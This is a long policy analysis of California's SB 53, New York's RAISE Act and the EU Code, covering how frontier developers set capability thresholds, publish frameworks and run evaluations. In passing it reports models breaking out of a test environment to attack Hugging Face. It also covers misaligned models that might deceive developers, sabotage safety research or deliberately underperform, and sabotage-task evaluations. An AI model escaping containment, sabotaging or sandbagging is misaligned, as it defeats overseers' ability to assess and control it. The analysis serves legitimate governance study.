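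The developer can also change the framework without anyone's approval. It must review the document at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, the 30-day deadline would let a developer drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later. The Attorney General could reply that the developer must comply with the framework it has published, so the old version binds it until the new one appears. The statute doesn't settle the point. The developer would have trouble hiding the change, though, because when it releases the model it must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework.

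### Must a developer have thresholds at all?

The phrase "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" can be read in two ways, and the difference matters most for a developer that would rather not commit itself.

On a narrow reading, the developer only has to disclose what it does. It could write that it judges each model as a whole without fixed thresholds, or that it doesn't use outside testers, and either statement would describe an approach. In its findings, the California Legislature gives this reading some support by stating its intent "to create more transparency" and adding that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. It also asks developers to report "the extent to which" third-party evaluators took part, and a developer could truthfully answer that none did.

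On a broader reading, the developer must have thresholds, test against them and apply safeguards. The law refers to thresholds "used by" the developer and to assessments "undertaken" under the paragraph on thresholds, wording that would make little sense if the developer had no thresholds or assessments. It defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document that announced no assessments or safeguards would hardly fit that definition. The Legislature also instructs courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes.

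The broader reading is more convincing for thresholds, assessments and safeguards, because each of those paragraphs builds on the one before. The narrow reading seems better for third parties, because the reference to the "extent" of their involvement fits a developer that used none, and nothing else in the law depends on their work. But even the broader reading doesn't help much against a weak framework, because the developer must have a threshold but still decides how high to set it and which test measures it. The section "Who decides which test result triggers a duty?" covers real disputes over such choices.

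### What the developer publishes at release

A large developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework for this model.

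A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, can serve as the report if it includes this information.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition has no minimum number of users, so a release to a few paying customers counts. Giving the model to outside testers doesn't count if their primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. So if outside testing produces an alarming result, the developer doesn't have to publish anything unless it deploys the model.

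The framework also affects which tests the public hears about. The duty to summarise assessments covers those carried out "pursuant to" the framework, so a developer that promises one broad study for each risk has less to summarise than one that promises ten. If a developer runs an extra experiment that the framework doesn't call for, it can argue that it need not mention the result. That argument has limits, because California prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk (see "What happens when an evaluation is wrong, missing or ignored?").

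SB 53 doesn't define "summary." The developer need not expressly state how many attempts the model had, which tools it used or how hard the testers tried to elicit its abilities. It is unclear whether the report must contain a score. "The model did not reach our biology threshold" is arguably a summary of a result, though a reader would expect "results" to include what the testers measured. The summary is public, but it is less detailed than the confidential Model Report that the EU's AI Office receives.

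A developer also decides for itself when an update requires a new report, because its framework must set out how it determines that a model is "substantially modified". The hypothetical EU provider in the previous section had to reassess its model before giving it more computing time per answer. In California, the same upgrade would require a new report only if it counted as a substantial modification under the developer's own framework, so two developers could treat it differently.

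A developer may redact its framework and transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This retention duty is narrower than a duty to keep test records. For example, a developer must keep test prompts that it wrote into the report and then redacted, but the redaction rule doesn't cover prompts it never included.

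### What the state hears about internal use

A company does not have to issue a transparency report while it uses a model only internally, for example to write software or help design the next model. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to the Office in writing.

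These summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which gives the public access to government documents, and the Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The Legislature's stated reason is that releasing such information could threaten public safety.

The duty is limited in two ways. First, a developer must submit a summary of "any assessment", but this provision doesn't itself require an assessment. That requirement has to come from the framework, which must describe how the developer assesses and manages the risks of internal use. Second, SB 53 requires the Office to review the incident reports it receives, but not the summaries. The Office must provide a secure way to submit summaries and then protect them. It has no express power to demand the underlying test results, and its annual report, required from 2027, covers only incidents.

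The summaries could still be useful. If a developer told the Office in March that internal use of its model posed little risk and an accident followed in May, investigators would have a dated record of that claim. Officials could also notice if a company sounded more worried from one quarter to the next, provided that someone reads the summaries and knows enough to interpret them.

### The two rules that New York dropped

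New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (New York State Senate, 2025) in June 2025. That text was stricter than the law that will take effect, and two of its rules would have applied directly to a developer that had tested its model.

The first barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (section 1421(2)). Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the developer had judged it acceptable. MultiState described the ban as applying to models that the developer itself judged too risky, but the text contains no such limit.

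The 2025 text defined "deploy" to include using a model, except for purposes such as developing or evaluating it. A company could therefore also have broken the ban by using a dangerous model in its own business, even if it sold access to no one.

An advantage of such a ban is that it doesn't depend on the developer's framework. A company would gain nothing by setting its threshold far too high, because a court would decide whether the release was unreasonably risky, not whether the model had crossed the company's threshold. But "unreasonable" is hard to apply in advance. The bill named no test or level of probability, so a developer with an ambiguous result would have had to guess how a court would judge it. Courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products, but they can usually draw on a record of past accidents, and there is little such record for frontier models and harms on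 this scale.

The other rule, section 1421(1)(d), obliged a developer to record the specific tests and results behind its assessments in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to make these records as and when reasonably possible, and keep them for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Repeating a hacking test, for example, would require at least the tasks, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. The 2025 text gave the attorney general and the state's emergency services a right to see the developer's nearly unredacted safety protocol on request, but it gave neither them nor outside researchers an equivalent right to the test records. The records would probably have mattered most in an investigation, where they would have prevented a developer from claiming that it had forgotten how it got a low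 score.

The bill had already lost some detail before June. As introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) would have required a protocol specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. That would have discouraged the vague promises that SB 53 allows. The introduced bill also required an annual independent audit. The text that passed included neither requirement.

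New York dropped both the ban and the replication records in 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which became the March amendment, repeals the entire 2025 article and replaces it. The new article requires only summaries of test results, as California does, and removes the attorney general's right to see the protocol on request. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the retreat to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. According to MultiState, Governor Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced all of it, and the sponsor negotiated to keep several of New York's own provisions.

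The ban and the record-keeping rule in the 2025 text may formally have been in force for about a week in March 2026. The text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so that day was 19 March 2026. She signed the amendment postponing the start to January 2027 on 27 March, a date that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also gives.

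### What New York's final Act adds to California's law

California requires a framework that "describes how" a developer "approaches" ten matters, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the same ten. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists these ten matters but concludes that the two laws mandate identical frameworks and transparency reports.

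"Handles" suggests something the developer actually does, which favours the broader reading on thresholds and safeguards. "In detail" gives New York's attorney general an argument against a framework made up of general statements. A developer could answer that the amendment was meant to align the two states, so a change of verb shouldn't create a new duty. That answer is weaker for "in detail", because New York's legislators must have had a reason to add those words to California's sentence. A company that wants a single framework for both states would be wise to write it to meet New York's wording.

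New York also gives the state more control over the summaries of internal-use risk. A developer may ask for a schedule other than every three months, but needs the agreement of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), the office within the Department of Financial Services that administers the Act. DIGIT may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The SB 53 provision that permits sharing covers incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries.

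A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with DIGIT and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This is the final Act's only express bar on operating a model, and no test result affects it. The statement covers:

- the developer's names and addresses
- its owners, meaning anyone with at least 5% of a privately held company or 50% of a publicly traded one
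- three people whom officials can contact.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

Lastly, DIGIT can make rules, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The Act's example is sending frameworks to the office. This power seems to cover a rule requiring developers to report how they elicited a model's abilities, but not a ban on risky releases, which is neither a reporting requirement nor a way to implement anything in the Act. In California, the only regulations that SB 53 expressly authorises the Office of Emergency Services to adopt are ones that recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

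By December 2026, the Department of Financial Services had opened a registration portal and issued guidance. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide published after 17 November, reports that large developers should register by 1 January 2027 and file their internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The summary for the first quarter of 2027 would then be due by 30 April. The guide mentions no formal regulation on how developers should test their models or how much a summary must contain.

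Some accounts overstate what developers must file. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local radio station's report from September, says developers will file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, but the Act requires only summaries of assessments. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks companies submit, but the Act only requires companies to publish them.

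### An invented result in both states

Suppose a large developer finishes training a frontier model in January 2027, when both laws are in force. Under its published framework, a model reaches the biology threshold if novices using it are at least 15 percentage points more likely to produce a workable plan for making a dangerous pathogen than novices with only a search engine. The developer promises that before releasing such a model, it will filter biological requests and have outside testers attack the filters.

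The developer recruits 200 volunteers and divides them at random. Of the 100 with the model, 31 produce a workable plan. Of the 100 without it, 18 do. The uplift is 13 points, and its standard error is

√(0.31 × 0.69/100 + 0.18 × 0.82/100) ≈ 0.06

or 6 points. The usual 95% range is about twice that on either side, so the true uplift could plausibly lie anywhere from 1 to 25 points.

The framework doesn't mention statistical uncertainty. The developer compares 13 with the threshold of 15 and concludes that the model is below it. Neither state requires the developer to add a margin, whereas under the EU's Code a margin of 2 points would have brought the model to the threshold. From February, the developer's engineers use the model throughout the company. The developer relies on the study to assess that internal use and finds the risk low. In June, it releases the model to the public without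 the filters.

Meanwhile, a researcher at the company repeats the study with a version of the model that she has trained further on biology papers, and measures an uplift of 21 points. The framework doesn't require this experiment, and the company treats it as exploratory.

| What the developer knows | What the public learns | What state officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| The 15-point threshold and the promised safeguards | Both, from the published framework, unless the developer can justify redacting them | The same as the public |
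| The study and its result | A summary in June; the figure of 13 points only if the developer includes it | The same in June; possibly some of it earlier, in a summary of internal-use risk |
| The assessment of internal use | Nothing | A confidential summary, due in New York by 30 April |
| The range of 1 to 25 points, the task, the scoring and the prompts | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it or an investigation uncovers it |
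| The exploratory result of 21 points | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

An outside expert would most want to see the last two rows. The range shows that the study was too small to tell whether the model had reached the threshold, and the exploratory result suggests that some further training could take the model well past it. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the state's new research centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it would see these results only if the developer published them.

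SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a researcher in such a job has reasonable cause to believe that releasing the model poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish her for telling California's Attorney General. Morrison Foerster points out that New York's RAISE Act has no such protection.

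If 35 of the 100 volunteers with the model had succeeded, the uplift would have been 17 points, and the developer would have had to apply the filters and arrange the outside testing it promised in its framework. Releasing the model without them would violate both laws. The developer could instead raise its threshold to 20 points. It would have to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and readers could then see that the threshold had moved shortly before or after a release. They could connect the change to the study only if the transparency report gave the 17-point figure.

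Under New York's 2025 text, by contrast, the attorney general could have argued that releasing the model without filters created an unreasonable risk even at the 13-point uplift originally measured, because the study was small and further training raised the uplift to 21 points. The developer would also have had to keep the study's task, prompts and scoring rules so that another team with access to the model could repeat the study with more volunteers.

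## Who decides which test result triggers a duty?

In the example above, the developer was legally required to use its filters once the model raised novices' success by 15 percentage points, a threshold the developer had chosen itself. California, New York and the EU's Code also leave real developers largely free to set their own thresholds. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes sample tiers but notes that the Code doesn't prescribe them and that developers may choose others. Whether a given score creates a legal duty therefore depends mostly on documents that the companies wrote.

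### The thresholds companies have chosen

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Area | High: the model can | Safeguards at High | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls; protection against misuse before release | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
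| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Security controls; protection against misuse for release; protection against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and execute new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
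| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Security controls | Fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

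To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks that it calls indicative thresholds. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the results. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. It then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a committee of the board, can approve or reject the recommendation, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

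Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team that staffed this process. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

A company also chooses how large a harm its thresholds should guard against. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The American statutes start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses figures close to the statutory ones, but it describes Tiers 2 and 3 for biology and hacking in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. The similar wording may not matter much for biology, since a pathogen that can kill 50 people may be able to kill many more. It could matter for hacking,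 because an attack that does $2 billion in damage may take far less skill than one that does $200 billion.

Companies also differ on which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It now calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Its Frontier Governance Framework defines no tiers for this risk, although the Code requires them for all four specified risks. The published framework is only a summary for EU purposes, so the version that the AI Office holds may define them. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and, according to a blog post by the firm Winsome Marketing, added one for harmful manipulation.

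Developers could write more precise thresholds. One of METR's sample tiers applies when a model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. Somebody would still have to choose the challenges, but two people with the same results would usually agree on whether the model had reached this threshold, whereas they could easily disagree about whether it can attack "reasonably hardened" targets.

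### "Reached", "cannot rule out" and "treated as reached"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026. It was the company's first launch at High in cybersecurity, though OpenAI didn't claim to have shown that the model belonged there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which rests on three tests:

- puzzles from professional-level hacking competitions
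- CVE-Bench, in which the model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications
- Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish.

Under OpenAI's rule, a model must pass three tests to count as High: attacks on simulated networks, CVE-Bench and competition puzzles. Passing all three doesn't prove that a model is High, partly because the simulated networks lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had lacked the required consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 network attacks, against 8 for its predecessor, and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, against 87%. The two models were level on the competition puzzles.

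OpenAI associates the CVE-Bench test with consistency. If that test determined whether a model needed High safeguards, the scores of a model that needed them and one that did not differed by three percentage points.

Other evidence suggested that the model lacked High capability. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave the model multi-stage attacks to solve under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out, and decided to treat the model as High.

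A model has *reached* a threshold if it has the ability that the threshold describes. A developer *cannot rule out* that the model has reached it when tests that used to show the model falling short no longer do. A developer *treats* the model as having reached the threshold when it decides to apply the safeguards despite the doubt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blurred these distinctions when he wrote on X, as quoted by Fortune (2026), that the model "hits 'high'".

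Developers have good reason to act when they "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous. Tests of this kind are better at showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous than at showing that it is dangerous, and a developer that waited for proof might not have it until an attack occurred. Acting early also imposes burdens. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required frequent users of its riskier hacking functions, some of whom were defending networks, to verify their identity.

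The legal effect of "treated as reached" is less clear. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for models that *reach* High. If a court held that treating a model as High commits the developer to every High safeguard, a cautious developer would take on duties that a less cautious one avoids, and might therefore be more inclined to rule High out next time. If a court held the opposite, a developer could say it was treating a model as High but choose which of the safeguards to apply. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI gives the practice as an example of its safety margins, but it writes only that it "has" treated models this way and doesn't promise to continue. The Code requires a safety margin, so its signatories have less choice.

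The same question came up at a higher level in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports that the company responded by monitoring all use of Astra with tools and requiring its strictest isolation for work on the model. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

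Many Astra projects stopped, but some training and evaluation continued under the new rules. It is unclear whether this was the halt OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" Critical isn't the same as "reached" Critical, or that its new requirements were the Critical standard it had to specify before continuing. But that standard wasn't in the framework. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not yet done so in August 2026. In September, OpenAI classified the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, as Critical.

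In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both can be true because a threshold can depend on whether the weapon is new as well as on how much the model helps.

OpenAI's tiers leave a similar gap. Tier 2 for biology covers novices making known weapons, and Tier 3 covers experts making new ones. A model that gave a trained team substantial help with a known pathogen might fit neither description and fall into Tier 1, the lowest, which includes "lowers barriers to experts". Such a model would probably help novices too, so the gap may be small in practice. Still, a model's tier depends heavily on which attacker the company had in mind when it wrote the threshold.

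### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires a developer to comply with its own framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that High capability in cybersecurity obliged OpenAI, under its framework, to protect against a misaligned model, meaning one that might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. OpenAI appeared not to have done so.

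The disagreement is over one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. In the risk column, OpenAI warns that models able to get around its technical controls could, in "conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine its ability to track all other risks. In the safeguards column, it requires protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" but does not mention autonomy.

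OpenAI reads the columns together. It says the safeguards address a danger that arises only if a model is also capable of long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex isn't. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

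The wording favors the critics, because OpenAI could have put the condition in the safeguards column and didn't. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI can point to another table, which lists a "misalignment" report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in models that are High in any area. That entry suggests OpenAI saw misalignment and long-range autonomy as linked, though one could also read it as covering every High model.

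OpenAI may not have needed an exemption. Under its framework, "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the accepted arguments for safety from a misaligned model. The company could therefore have accepted that the requirement applied and argued in its safeguards report that the model's limited autonomy met it. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had to decide whether the evidence was good enough to serve as a safeguard.

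That evidence was mixed. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts agreed. It also admitted it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI itself wrote in the system card that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

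This doesn't contradict the company's position outright, because its definition of long-range autonomy requires a model to be able to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction, including tricking people where necessary. A model can improve a lot without being able to do that. But Apollo Research, an outside tester, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on a set of sabotage tasks, against 0.66 for its predecessor, and cautioned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's lack of capability. Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage and tested it in a simple setting, so the result doesn't show that the model could escape notice inside a real company.

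OpenAI handled the same kind of doubt in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out High hacking ability, so it assumed the ability was there. It also lacked a definitive test for long-range autonomy, but it accepted proxy tests as showing that the ability was absent. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as autonomy results far below any plausible threshold. Without such a reason, a developer could apply precaution only where the resulting safeguards are convenient.

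The Midas Project's case also has a weak point, because the disputed line in the framework refers to large-scale internal deployment. Selling the model to customers would not by itself have triggered it. The group would have to show that OpenAI used the model widely within the company, or rely on the framework's more general promise to minimise the associated risks before release.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no decision on the complaint is known. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The case may therefore not settle what a developer's framework means.

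A similar complaint would be harder to bring today. In the tables of its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes the tiers and gives examples, but doesn't attach particular safeguards to any of them. In the text, it promises "appropriate" mitigations and no deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The line that the Midas Project relied on is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still follows but no longer presents as its framework under California law. The Attorney General could reply that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce the stricter Preparedness Framework on that basis.

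### When a developer rewrites its thresholds

A developer that dislikes its threshold can change it. California's 30-day rule requires the developer to publish a justification, but the justification doesn't have to be convincing. ARI, an American policy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy", even if doing so makes the public less safe.

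Signatories of the EU's Code have less freedom to change their tiers. They must record the change in a log and keep their framework "state-of-the-art", which the Code, as METR quotes it, defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Suppose a provider raises its biology tier so that its next model falls below it. The AI Office could compare the new tier with published research as well as with other companies' tiers, and could reject the change even if competitors had made the same one. It would still have to establish where the forefront lies, and experts may disagree about that.

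Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how large a permitted change can be. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. A developer that made this change to its framework under SB 53 would have to publish the new text and explain the change, but it could give its competitors' failure to pause as the explanation. Under the Code, the developer could drop its promise to pause, but it would still have to follow the separate rule that it may proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

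There is some logic to such a change. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the world may end up with the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards. But every developer can make this argument at the same time, each citing the others.

OpenAI built an adjustment of this kind into its framework from the start. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it:

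- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
- finds that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk
- acknowledges the adjustment publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions are stricter than anything in SB 53. But the clause is already in the framework, so OpenAI could argue that using it complies with the framework rather than changing it, and that the 30-day rule therefore doesn't apply. The last condition also depends on how strong the other developer's safeguards are. If that developer has almost none, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still have stronger ones.

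Sometimes a developer has to rewrite its thresholds because its models' capabilities have advanced beyond what they were written for. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the document as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. A law that froze thresholds would have prevented useful changes as well as self-serving ones. But the timing of a revision can be a problem, because a company that writes the rules for Critical models while it has one waiting for release knows what it would lose under each possible rule.

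### Should the state set the thresholds?

The argument for letting developers set the thresholds is that they know their models best and can change the thresholds quickly. A developer has access to its model before anyone else, can test it throughout training, and can build a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The tests also go out of date quickly. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI revised its hacking tests in five successive system cards, adding simulated networks and removing puzzles that had become trivial. If a legislature had written a pass mark into law in April 2025, by February 2026 the law would have referred to a test that OpenAI had replaced.

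These points support leaving the *tests* to developers more than the *thresholds*. OpenAI kept the same description of High while it changed the tests. A state could likewise decide how much help with a weapon is too much, and let specialists work out from year to year how to measure it. Companies also don't always know more than the state, which has better information about nuclear weapons development. OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study that subject outside a classified setting, and it plans to consult the government on the risk.

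The main argument against letting companies set their own thresholds is the conflict of interest. When OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it had to move research projects to new environments and leave others paused. It estimated that monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI accepted these burdens, which counts in its favour, but a company under more financial pressure would have the same discretion and a stronger reason to find that its model was just below the threshold.

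ARI proposes letting a federal agency set and enforce standards, starting from the best practices companies have already adopted. That would stop a developer from falling far behind its competitors' practices, but it would do little if every company had set its thresholds too high.

California may now go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations from four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Under the recommendations, "the state, not companies themselves," would set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the governor's announcement, carried by Random Lengths News. CalMatters reported that these would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards. The state could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. These are still only proposals,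 but legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, neither of which requires the state to set a threshold.

A state could set a baseline standard without setting the capability threshold itself. It could require every developer to have a measurable threshold for biological weapons but let each choose the level. That would prevent empty frameworks but not lenient ones. Alternatively, the state could define the level, for example as a given amount of help to novices, and require the same safeguards from every developer whose model reaches it. A developer could then no longer escape a duty by rewriting its framework, though it could still dispute whether its model had reached the level. If the state set the level too low, it would restrict useful models. If it set the level too high, developers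 could defend themselves by saying they had met the official standard, which they can't do now.

The expert panel wants the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design new AI, which would be hard to do unless the state set a threshold for how much automation is too much. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is one possible choice, but it comes very late, since a model crosses it only after fully automating AI research. The panel also recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could base an earlier limit on that figure instead of a capability test.

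## How reliable are the evaluations the laws depend on?

The EU's Code contains detailed standards for measuring whether a model has reached a threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain none, so in California and New York a careless test can determine whether a developer must apply safeguards.

### Standards for a good test

In a full assessment, a signatory of the Code must test its model with "high scientific and technical rigour". In Appendix 3.1 and the glossary, Samwald and colleagues divide this into three properties:

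- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as the testers ran it. A provider might show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs under varied conditions, a calculation of statistical power, or a close reading of transcripts.
- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. A provider might document how the test environment differs from the real world.
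- Reproducibility means that other researchers get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

These methods are only examples. The Code sets no minimum number of runs and no confidence level.

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires the provider to use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability or that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. At a minimum, testers must get as much out of the model as the attackers in the provider's risk scenarios could, and give it the tools it is likely to have in real products. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test its safeguards too, including against people who try to break them.

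Appendix 3.4 covers people and resources. A relevant doctorate or three years' experience would normally qualify a tester. The team needs a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can spot when a software fault or a refusal has lowered a score. It also needs time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, though this is only a guide.

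A developer whose framework under SB 53 or the RAISE Act calls for only one afternoon of testing may stop testing after that.

### Two kinds of error

A test can miss an ability the model has (a false negative) or indicate one it lacks (a false positive). The legal effects of these errors depend on the duty.

| Duty | After a false negative | After a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| EU classification | A provider may win an exemption for a model that does carry systemic risk | The Commission may designate a model that carries no such risk |
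| Tiers under the EU's Code | The provider accepts a risk that it should have reduced | The provider delays or restricts a harmless model |
| Promises in a framework under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | The developer leaves out safeguards that the model needs | The developer owes safeguards that the model doesn't need |
| Transparency report in California and New York | The developer still publishes a summary, but a falsely reassuring one | The developer publishes a falsely alarming summary |
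| Incident report | No change, because an incident triggers the duty whatever the tests showed | No change |

It is debatable whether a false negative removes a duty or only leaves the developer unaware of it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider to mitigate systemic risks, which exist whether or not a test has found them. In the American states, the answer depends on how the developer worded its framework. If the framework promises filters for any model that "reaches" the biology threshold, a developer whose tests missed the ability has arguably broken its promise without knowing it. If the framework promises filters for any model that scores above 50% on a named test, the developer has kept its promise, because the model scored no higher than that.

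Vanschoren writes that classifying AI models too broadly under the EU's rules could stifle innovation and burden smaller companies, while classifying them too narrowly could leave serious dangers unaddressed. A false positive immediately affects the developer by delaying its product, whereas a false negative mostly harms strangers, who may suffer much later. A developer that tests its own models therefore has more reason to look for errors in an alarming result than in a reassuring one.

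### What ten runs can show

Even a well-designed test's results depend heavily on chance when testers can run it only a few times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

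In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

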